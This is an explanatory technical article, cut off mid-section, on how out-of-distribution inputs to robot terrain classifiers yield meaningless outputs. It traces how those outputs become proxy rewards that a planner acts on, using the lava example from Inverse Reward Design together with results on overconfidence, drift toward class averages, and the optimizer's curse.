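# Out-of-distribution inputs to robot perception and their effect on reward evaluations

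## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how does a robot turn what it sees into a reward?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike anything in a model's training data, so those data do not determine what the model should output. The term comes from machine learning. OOD inputs matter for robots because many robots use a learned perception module to choose a route. The module processes camera images or lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses), and the robot uses the output to score each possible route and takes the one with the best score. When the ground ahead is unlike the training data, the module still produces an output, and the robot chooses its route from the resulting scores.

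*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt. She then writes a reward, based on that system's output, that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. But Rob comes to lava, which Alice never considered. The classifier's output on lava is meaningless, so the resulting reward is arbitrary, and Rob may well drive into the lava.

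The story is invented and few robots will ever meet lava, but each part of Rob's software has a counterpart on real vehicles.

### From sensor reading to plan

The data pass through four stages. The first is the sensor reading, a raw image of the ground ahead. No error has occurred yet, because the image is accurate even when it shows lava. The second is the perception output, which the classifier produces from the image and which is usually a label or a set of probabilities over terrain types. The third is the reward evaluation, which turns the perception output into a number. The fourth is the plan, the sequence of movements that Rob will carry out.

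A reward is a number that scores how good a state or a whole trajectory is. Roboticists often work with costs instead, and a cost is the same quantity with its sign reversed. The reward in Alice's story has a simple form that many real systems share:

r = w·φ

Here φ is a list of features, such as how much of each terrain type the perception module reports, and w is a list with one weight per feature. The software multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. In a simulated version of the story, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the target a weight of +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. A patch that the module reports as 70% dirt and 30% grass then scores 0.07 − 0.06, or 0.01, so it is barely worth crossing.

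The planner is the software that compares possible future movements by their total reward and picks one. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Some robots make a new plan at every moment and others follow a policy they learned earlier, but in both cases the reward determines which behaviour counts as good.

The true reward scores outcomes as Alice would want them scored, and it penalises lava heavily. The formula in Rob's software is a proxy reward, Alice's attempt to write down what she wants, and it may differ from the true reward. She could not have found the difference by testing Rob on lawns and dirt paths, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce exactly the same driving there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their remedy on this fact, by having the robot infer which other rewards Alice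 might have meant. Rob in the story is a literal planner, which means it maximises the proxy reward without considering that the formula might be wrong.

*Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot that works this way. A small wheeled robot takes colour images, and segmentation software divides them into patches of uniform material. One neural network predicts how each patch reflects light across many wavelengths, and a smaller network turns that prediction into a terrain label. The software projects the labels onto the ground to build a cost map, in which grass has a higher cost than asphalt. In each cycle, a planner scores 1,024 candidate trajectories and combines them in a weighted sum. In the outdoor test, a planner that used only the geometry of the ground cut diagonally across the grass.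 With terrain costs added, the robot took a longer route on asphalt. The labels changed the route as intended, so a wrong label could also lead the robot onto a worse one.

*TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) uses something close to the formula above on a larger off-road vehicle. For each cell of a ground map, its network predicts the proportions of dirt, bush, rock and other classes, and the cost function multiplies each proportion by a cost that engineers tune for that class. The cost is higher for taller obstacles, and in the field tests it also grew with the square of the vehicle's speed.

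Those per-class costs are hard to set well even for familiar terrain. *How Does It Feel?* (2022), a paper on learning terrain costs from experience, notes that there is no obvious way to translate the classes people use for terrain into costs a planner can use, and that engineers often hard-code the translation. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) adds that tuning such costs to capture how a vehicle behaves on different surfaces takes considerable expertise.

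### A classifier with no "none of these"

Alice's classifier is closed-set, which means that it must divide its probability among a fixed list of known classes. Such a network computes a raw score for each class and then usually applies the softmax function. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are all positive and add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 for dirt, 1 for grass and 0 for target become 67%, 24% and 9%.

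Softmax percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same percentages as scores of 10, 9 and 8, so the percentages don't show whether all the scores were low. Whatever the input, some class gets the highest percentage. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), an early attempt to let neural networks reject unknown objects, makes this point about softmax.

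One fix is to add a class called "other" and train it on assorted things that are neither grass nor dirt, which helps with whatever the engineers thought to include. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", which appear in training as negative examples, from "unknown unknowns", which do not appear in training at all, so nobody can train a detector on them. Lava was an unknown unknown for Alice, who would presumably have penalised it if she had thought to include it in her "other" class.

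Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, explain that misclassifying a novel object matters more for a robot than for a photo-tagging service because the classifier's output can lead to physical action, and a confident mistake gives no warning. The robot that Prajapati and colleagues built has the same limitation. Its classifier ends in a softmax and was trained on six terrain types: asphalt, brick, grass, ice, sand and tile. The researchers held back five others, including gravel, mulch and turf. When they showed the network turf, it predicted a reflectance curve with roughly the right shape but a consistently wrong magnitude. The classifier can assign that curve only one of the six training labels, so it cannot output "turf".

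### Kinds of novelty

Lava is an extreme case, and most of the unfamiliar inputs that a terrain robot meets are familiar things in unfamiliar conditions. Wet grass and grass at night are still grass, but their pixels differ from those in a training set of dry lawns at noon. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Self-Supervised Visual Terrain Classification from Unsupervised Acoustic Feature Learning* (2019) describes new footage of a terrain classifier's known surfaces, filmed at dusk under artificial light, which altered the hues and added heavy motion blur. The paper notes that artificially distorting the training images, the usual technique, cannot easily reproduce these effects. Similar surfaces can also look different in daylight. *STERLING* (2023), which learns about terrain from touch and motion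 as well as vision, shows six pieces of pavement that look quite different from one another but feel much the same to the robot.

Class frequencies can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose Alice collects her training images in a place that is mostly dirt and then sends Rob to a park that is mostly lawn. Grass looks the same as before, but a classifier trained mostly on dirt will tend to label ambiguous patches as dirt, even though in the park they are more likely to be grass.

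Lava is a new class, so none of the labels on the list is correct. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which built a test set for this case, calls it semantic shift and defines it as having no overlap between the training labels and the test labels. The simulated maps in *Inverse Reward Design* isolate this shift because the ratio of dirt to grass is 7 to 3 in both training and testing, and the test maps only add 5% lava.

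In a less clear-cut case, the ground's appearance no longer indicates what lies beneath. *STERLING* describes a pavement, a patch of grass and a forest trail, all covered in fallen leaves. They look alike, but a robot driving over them would sense three different surfaces. If the training images were taken in summer, the link between appearance and terrain has changed by autumn, which is close to what the literature calls concept shift.

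Whether something unfamiliar counts as a known class that looks different or as a new class depends partly on which classes the engineers have listed. Meng and colleagues had no snow in their training data, but the season meant they could test only in deep snow. They added "snow" and "snow trail" as classes, labelled 15 lidar scans and trained the network further, though a snow-covered trail could also count as a trail that looks different. Separate classes were sensible because snow gives a vehicle less grip than dirt and so should have its own traversal cost, but the team could add them only because it knew about the snow beforehand.

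### Two views, and no agreed definition

Each kind of shift above is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data in use. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe both this view and another, which they call functional uncertainty. The second view concerns where a particular trained model is competent and for which individual inputs its predictions deserve confidence. Part of what limits that competence is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and could be reduced with more.

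An input can be out-of-distribution under one view and not the other. A muddy hollow that appears once in ten thousand training images is part of the training distribution, but the model may handle it badly because it had so few examples to learn from. A photograph taken at dusk may come from a clearly different distribution and still get the right label. The distributional view is useful for questions about averages, such as how much accuracy a fleet of robots will lose in winter. A robot facing one patch of ground needs an estimate of whether its model will be right about that patch. Sinha and colleagues add that competence depends on what the prediction is for, so one could measure a drone's vision model by how well the drone lands.

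They also say that no precise definition of OOD data is generally accepted, and other papers support this. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls test data OOD whenever their joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data, which, read strictly, covers almost any change. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the application determine what "distribution" means and reports that most work on detection looks only for new classes. Definitions of "semantic shift" also vary. *ImageNet-OOD* defines it by labels that do not overlap, while the 2025 survey defines it by the relationship between input and label.

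*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to decide in practice which inputs are out of distribution (OOD). The researchers brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear whether the pictures at 80.4% are OOD, since the model still gets four in five of them right. An accuracy threshold could determine whether a set of images counts as OOD, but not whether a single image does. Images from new classes are easier to judge, because a cat-or-dog classifier cannot be right about a frog.

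In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns a policy from rewards, the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is even less precise. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that "OOD" does not specify what changed. They list five things that can change: the starting situations, how the world produces observations, how the policy's actions are carried out, the physics and the reward. For example, darkness changes the observations, and ice changes the physics. A method that copes with one change may fail at another. None of the studies they selected for mapping had tested a change in the observations, which is the most directly relevant to a camera.

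The definition at the head of this section is a workable compromise for a robot's perception module. It covers lava, and it also covers wet grass if the training images don't determine the right answer for wet grass.

### Three faults that look alike

An onlooker who sees Rob drive into lava cannot tell what went wrong, because at least three different faults end that way.

The failure may be a percept fault, in which the percept, the perception module's output for a particular input, is wrong. The classifier labels lava as dirt, the weight on dirt is reasonable, and the planner finds a good route across what the map shows as dirt. In a reward fault, the module labels the lava correctly but the reward gives it the wrong weight, perhaps because Alice never thought about that weight and left it at zero. In a planning fault, the label is right and the penalty is heavy, but the planner still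 fails. A planner that samples candidate trajectories might draw none that goes around the lava. One that averages its candidates might blend a route to the left with a route to the right and produce a path through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate both of the first two situations, one with a lava indicator whose weight Alice's tests never determined and one with no lava indicator at all. They describe the whole problem as a misspecified reward, because Alice defined her reward through the classifier, and the two together form a single function that differs from the one she intended. That description is fair, but separating classifier errors from weight errors is more useful to someone who has to repair the robot. New training images labeled as lava correct what the robot perceives but don't fix a bad weight on lava, and a large penalty for lava has no effect if the classifier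 never reports any.

To tell the faults apart, researchers need to record what happens inside the pipeline. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation with models that take in both images and text, checks whether the model named the right kind of obstacle and whether its predicted route succeeded for each trajectory. For the two models with the lowest success rates, the most common failure was a wrong obstacle combined with a failed route, at 63.4% and 61.4%. The study classifies a right obstacle with a failed route as pure planning failure. However, this category would also include reward faults, since a model can name an obstacle correctly and still give it too little weight.

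A wrong label on a failed route also does not prove that the label caused the failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests agents that navigate by spoken or written instructions, observes that many errors along a route do no harm. Its procedure looks for errors in perception, memory, planning and decision, works out which of them led to the failure, and attributes the failure to the earliest of those.

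The snow test by Meng and colleagues shows why that sort of care is needed. Their vehicle drove 1.1 km over terrain that its original training data lacked, and people had to intervene twice. The researchers mainly blamed odometry, the vehicle's running estimate of its own movement, which went wrong when the wheels slipped. These odometry errors also smeared the cost map along the direction of travel, producing a faulty percept that better labeling of snow would not have fixed.

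## What does a classifier output when it is shown something it was never trained on?

A trained network is a fixed function that gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same image. The classifier's output on lava is therefore not random, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward that Rob computes on lava "arbitrary".

Which function Alice's training run produced is arbitrary, because many functions classify her grass and dirt images equally well, and nothing in those images favours one over another on lava. Similarly, x = 3, y = 7 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10, but x − y is −4 in the first solution and 8 in the second, so the equation doesn't determine x − y.

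D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. To see how such models differ on other data, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights, and all of them labelled about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The researchers then tested them on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies chose different labels for 50.9% of these images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

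Even so, the copies' outputs were not independent. Their average accuracy on ObjectNet was 25.9%, so two copies were both right on at most about a quarter of the images. Yet they agreed on almost half, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Their shared training data and architecture evidently led to some of the same mistakes.

A change of sensor can also expose differences between networks that perform alike on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared two copies by how well the predicted probabilities matched the real frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth type that was new to both.

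All of these test images had a correct answer among the network's classes. Lava has none, so the training data presumably constrain the output on lava even less. But the architecture and training method still shape that output, and researchers have found two tendencies that seem to contradict each other. The network can become almost certain of some class, or it can drift towards an average answer.

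### Certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), becomes almost certain of its prediction if its input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so its layers combine into one affine function, which is a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. When a unit switches, the network computes a different affine function. A network has finitely many units, so they have finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine function. This also holds for networks with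 convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

As a number α grows, the scaled input αx moves outward along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, a single affine function gives all the class scores.

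In this last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of the matrix for class k and a_k is a constant. The gap between the scores of classes k and l is therefore

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The second term is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α, so the gap between the class with the largest v·x and each other class grows steadily. The softmax probability of that class is 1/(1 + Σe^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes, so it tends to 1. The proof requires that no two rows of the matrix be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any" direction because exact ties for the largest v·x are vanishingly rare.

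Suppose Alice's network gives an input scores of 2 for target, 1 for dirt and 0 for grass, the input already lies in the last region, and the constants are zero. Softmax gives the target a probability of about 0.67. Multiplying the input by 5 changes the scores to 10, 5 and 0, which raises the target's probability to about 0.993. The probability rises because the gaps between the scores have grown, even though the classes rank in the same order and the input is no more like a target than before.

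A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, but scaling the input further brings the overconfidence back. A temperature of 5 cancels the effect in the example, but multiplying the original input by 25 brings the target's probability back to 0.993.

The effect depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the input's distance to the training examples. Those scores approach zero far from all the examples, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Smoother units than the ReLU do not necessarily help. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, using the GELU, a smoother unit common in transformers. In 14 of them, the output grew without limit in both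 directions. These networks predicted a number instead of a class, but the theorem about classifiers also relies on scores that keep growing.

Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a standard spread for each input, so the layers after it never receive very large numbers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in idealised, infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the training data. In the paper's tests on one-dimensional toy problems, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it levelled off. Bounded scores can still give high confidence. For example, if the scores level off at 10 for the target and at 5 and 0 for the other two classes, the target still gets a probability of 0.993.

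### Images cannot move arbitrarily far away

The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because its main assumption is that the input space is unbounded. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so a picture of lava cannot be 25 times brighter than white.

The researchers also tested whether the networks stay confident when pixel values are kept within the valid range. They first scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They then moved every out-of-range pixel value back to the nearest valid one. Across four training sets, the networks remained more than 95% confident on 98.7%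 to 99.9% of these images.

So the network can be badly overconfident even on images whose pixel values are within the valid range. But multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it at 1 sets nearly nine in ten values to maximum brightness, and no terrain looks like that to a working camera. The experiment therefore does not show how often a robot would encounter inputs that cause this overconfidence.

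Training can move the problem further from the training data without removing it. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The median multiplier rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Drift towards an average answer

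In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

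For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant that its output drifts toward is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 60% of Alice's training images show dirt, 30% show grass and 10% show the target, the constant is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network whose output reached this constant would label lava as dirt only because dirt was the most common class in training. The probability of 0.6 is appropriately low, but a planner that reads only the top label doesn't receive it.

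Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one text dataset, then tested them on altered versions of the data or on versions from different sources. The test data included images with added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. The networks used three loss functions: cross-entropy for predicting classes, mean squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a number together with its uncertainty.

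To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, the researchers trained a simple model to tell the two sets apart. The OOD score is the average probability this model gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the model could not distinguish the sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The distance between the network's outputs and the optimal constant solution generally shrank as the score rose, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

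The researchers acknowledge that the score would be high for a test set made up of one unusual kind of training image, even if the network had learned that kind well. The text result also needs some caution because they kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift, and a network is often less confident on its mistakes anyway.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what each layer does to its input. A layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In the trained networks they examined, the weights responded strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and features from training images lay mostly along those directions. Features from shifted images were less aligned with them, so the multiplication gave smaller results, and the shrinkage built up from layer to layer. Near the output, most of what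 was left came from the biases, which are the same for every input.

The researchers also calculated what the network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, leaving only the biases. The result was close to the optimal constant solution. They proved parts of this account for simplified ReLU networks. In those proofs, the link between the biases and the class frequencies also requires that the training examples closest to the decision boundary have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

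The constant that a network drifts towards depends on its loss function, so a designer can choose it. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a correct CIFAR-10 label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and declining to answer 0. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. Averaged over the training images, any particular label is right a tenth of the time and earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the constant solution favours declining. This network declined more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, since declining was never the right label in its training data.

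Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. When the researchers altered digit images to mislead a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking and the outputs moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but the network predicted higher ages when the photographs contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

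### Distance, direction and resemblance

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two tendencies by assigning them to different kinds of network. They attribute unbounded growth only to networks that predict numbers, have no normalisation layers and place no limit on their outputs. They point out that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit. But this does not refute Hein and colleagues' theorem, because softmax produces a probability close to 1 when the scores grow apart. They argue for the reconciliation but did not test it in an experiment.

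The output depends on how far the input has moved from the training data and in which direction. For example, a network might choose between dirt and grass with a last layer that receives two features but uses only the first. The score gap in favour of dirt is that feature plus a bias of 0.4. When both features are zero, softmax gives dirt a probability of 0.60, which is the optimal constant solution if 60% of the training images show dirt.

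| Input | Features | Score gap | Probability of dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dirt | (3.0, 0.2) | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Glowing lava | (0.2, 3.0) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Glowing lava, features multiplied by 20 | (4.0, 60.0) | 4.4 | 0.99 |
| Lava with a dull brown crust | (2.8, 1.1) | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The features of glowing lava are about as large as those of dirt, but they point mostly in a direction that has little effect on the last layer's output. The bias therefore dominates, and the output is close to the constant, as Kang and colleagues would predict. Multiplying the features by 20 multiplies the small part that affects the output, which makes the classifier nearly certain, as in the theorem. Both results can therefore hold for the same network. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a new scene is more likely to change the direction of the features than to multiply them by 20.

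The crusted lava doesn't have to be far from the training data to get a confident answer. It shares most of the features that the network uses to recognise dirt, so it gets almost the same answer with almost the same confidence. Measurements by Hein and colleagues suggest that resemblance to the training data does raise confidence. Their digit classifier gave its top class an average probability of 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey photographs of objects and animals. Letters were also the hardest to correct, since training on altered noise lowered the average to 24% for clothing but only to 75% for letters. Some letters are nearly identical to digits, though, and a person might also read a handwritten O as a zero.

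These tests on new classes matter for the lava example because Kang and colleagues studied only covariate shift, where every sketch or blurred face still had a correct answer of the kind the model was trained to give. Their explanation doesn't depend on such an answer existing, so one might expect some drift on new classes too. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier is consistent with a partial drift. Its average top probability was 95% on its own test images and between 74% and 80% on photographs from four other collections. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a complete drift would have lowered the figure to 10%. The classifier was somewhat less confident on photographs of unfamiliar things, but still far more confident than it should have been.

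It is an open question whether today's large pretrained vision models behave the same way. The deepest image network in Kang and colleagues' experiments was a ResNet-50, a design about ten years old, and Ziomek and colleagues demonstrated the effect of layer normalisation mainly on small networks. D'Amour and colleagues provide some older evidence on pretraining. They fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. Two of these copies disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet images, about half the rate for the ResNet-50s. But that was still 2.7 times the pretrained copies' rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes, so pretraining made the outputs less arbitrary but did not remove the problem.

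### An extra class that wins far from the data

Adding a "none of these" class is not enough to avoid the theorem's result, because the new class's score also grows in proportion to distance, and any class's score may grow fastest. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes how the network computes the extra score. The new score is a sum of the squared last-layer features, each multiplied by a positive weight. Far enough away, it exceeds the other scores, which grow only in proportion to distance.

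This guarantees that, for a ReLU network under much the same mild condition as in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost any ray. But this may happen only far along the ray. Suppose the target's score is 2α, as in Alice's example, and the extra class's score is 0.1α². At α = 5 the scores are 10 and 2.5, and the network still gives the target a probability of 99%. The extra class has the higher score only beyond α = 20.

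An image whose pixels stay in the normal range may never get that far from the training data, so the guarantee offers little protection against crusted lava. For unfamiliar images closer to the training data, Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted photographs. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. It accepted none of the noise multiplied by 10,000. On more realistic test sets, their network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 25.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary network.

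That is a large improvement, but an extra class without the squared features did about as well on the realistic tests, at 27.5%. Most of the benefit on those tests seems to come from the assorted photographs.

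## How does a meaningless classification become a reward that a planner acts on?

A classifier shown lava may assign it to a familiar class with near certainty, or its output may drift towards the average of its training labels. Either way, the next piece of software converts the output into a reward. The conversion method limits how wrong the reward can be and sometimes determines whether it is too high or too low.

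The example below uses Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava's true reward is −10, a figure invented for this example. Rob moves on a grid, and each move earns him the reward of the cell where it ends.

### Rewards that cannot go low enough

The simplest interface passes only the top label to the planner. *GANav* (2021), a system that segments terrain for outdoor robots, projects these labels onto the ground and assigns zero cost to smooth terrain and rising costs to rough, bumpy, forbidden and obstacle regions. *Learning to Drive Off Road on Smooth Terrain in Unstructured Environments* (2020) describes earlier work in which predicted labels set the cost of each grid cell and Dijkstra's algorithm found the lowest-cost route. Under such an interface, Rob's lava cell is worth +1, +0.1 or −0.2, depending on its label, and even the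 lowest of these values, for grass, is 9.8 too high.

A second kind of interface uses all the probabilities, multiplying each one by its class's reward and adding up the results:

r = 1 × p(target) + 0.1 × p(dirt) − 0.2 × p(grass)

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so r is a weighted average of the three known rewards. It can't fall below −0.2, the smallest of them, or rise above +1. Training or recalibrating the classifier can't change these limits, because they come from the formula. Lava's true value is −10, so r overvalues it by at least 9.8.

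Adding a worse class to the list widens the range of rewards the formula can produce. If Alice had included cliffs at −10, the formula could produce −10 for lava, but only if the classifier were certain that the lava was a cliff. An even split between cliff and dirt would give −4.95. Real lists often contain such a class, like the obstacle class in *GANav*.

Alice could also skip the classifier and fit a linear reward directly to raw sensor features. In one simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, each described by 50 numbers, and fitted the reward by linear regression. Because this method has no softmax, the reward can fall outside the range −0.2 to +1.

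To see what can happen, take two raw features, yellowness and brightness, that are both 1 on the target and both 0 on dirt. A constant of 0.1 gives dirt the right reward. The target then comes out right whenever the two weights add up to 0.9, and Alice's examples don't determine how to divide the 0.9 between them. Now Rob meets lava with a yellowness of 0 and a brightness of 3:

| Weight on yellowness | Weight on brightness | Reward for dirt | Reward for target | Reward for lava |
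|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +1 | +2.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.1 | +1 | +1.45 |
| 2.9 | −2 | +0.1 | +1 | −5.9 |

With the weights in the last row, Rob would stay well away from the lava. With those in any other row, he would prefer the lava to the target. Regression methods that penalise large weights produce the even split, which gives the lava a higher reward than the target. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) analyse this kind of case for choices such as where to settle refugees. In their example, two features nearly always move together in the data, but only one of them affects the outcome. The fitted model splits the weight between them and predicts well until a new policy produces cases where the two features no longer move together.

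### The average is not a cautious answer

A network's output often drifts towards an average on unfamiliar inputs. Whether that average works as a hedge depends on the rewards. The table shows the probability-weighted reward for a lava cell if the output drifts all the way to the class frequencies in training.

| Training images | Reward for lava | Compared with known terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of target, dirt and grass | +0.30 | Three times dirt |
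| 10% target, 60% dirt, 30% grass | +0.10 | Equal to dirt |
| 70% dirt, 30% grass | +0.01 | Below dirt, above grass |
| 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass, 5% cliff at −10 | −0.49 | Below grass |

With equal shares, the sum is (1 + 0.1 − 0.2)/3 = 0.3, and Rob will leave a dirt path to drive on lava. Engineers often balance training classes so that the network learns the rare ones properly, but here balancing raises the sum, because targets are rare on the ground and have the highest reward. With 70% dirt and 30% grass, the proportions on the simulated training maps, Rob prefers dirt to lava but would still drive over lava to avoid grass.

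Averaging leads to caution only in the last row, where the training data contain a serious hazard. With dirt and grass in a ratio of 7 to 3, lava's average reward falls below grass's once cliffs make up just over 2% of the images. Even then, a planner that receives only the top label gets "dirt" and therefore a reward of +0.1.

Kang and colleagues' experiment, in which a network could decline to answer, met the same condition by design, because wrong labels carried a heavy penalty. On shifted images, their reward-predicting network earned far more reward than an ordinary classifier and came fairly close to a benchmark policy whose confidence the researchers had calibrated on those images. Alice's rewards include no such penalty. Her worst known outcome is a strip of grass, so no very bad outcome lowers the average over her training images.

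### The planner picks out the errors

The calculation so far covers one lava cell at a time. A planner compares many cells and goes to the one it rates best, so the errors it acts on are not a random sample.

Suppose a map has five lava cells, and the classifier labels each one independently as target, dirt or grass with equal probability. The chance that it labels at least one of them target is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 0.87. If a falsely labelled cell is nearer than the real target, Rob drives to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the poor results of their literal planner on classified terrain to the fairly good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as target. The chance is higher on larger maps with more lava cells. If each lava cell has a one-in-twenty chance of being labelled target, there is at least one false target 23% of the time with five cells and more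 than 99% of the time with a hundred.

The average reward of a lava cell in this example is +0.3, but the highest-reward cell of the five averages about +0.88. Picking the maximum adds about 0.58 to the error without any change in the classifier.

This effect is well known in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that when someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, reproduced on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

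The proof is that the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, so its average must be at least that option's true value, which no option exceeds. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of convex functions such as the maximum. The disappointment also grows with the number of options, and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, calculate it as 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options and 1.74 for fifteen. A planner like the one Prajapati and colleagues used, which scores 1,024 candidate trajectories per cycle, has many more chances to choose an overestimated one, although overlapping trajectories share most of their errors.

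Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate the disappointment into two parts. Systematic bias comes from estimates that are too high to begin with, and selection bias comes from choosing the highest. They analysed 5,610 highway contracts in California, where the state usually took the lowest bid and final costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion in total. They attributed about 24% of the excess to systematic bias and 67% to selection, but the share for systematic bias could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%.

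In Rob's case, by contrast, most of the error is systematic. The best-looking lava cell scores +0.88 on average but has a true reward of −10, an error of 10.88. The average lava cell scores +0.3, so 10.3 of the error is systematic and only 0.58 comes from selection among the lava cells. The textbook optimiser's curse therefore explains little of the error's size. Selection matters more for where Rob goes, because a maximising planner compares the lava cells with everything else on the map. The rewards for dirt and grass are right, so the cells that look better than they are will all be lava.

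### When similar cells share the same error

The figure of 0.87 assumes that the network's errors are independent, which is unrealistic for five patches of the same lava. The patches have similar colour and texture, the light is the same, and the same network classifies them all. If they looked identical, the network would give them all the same label, and the chance of a false target would be one in three regardless of the number of cells.

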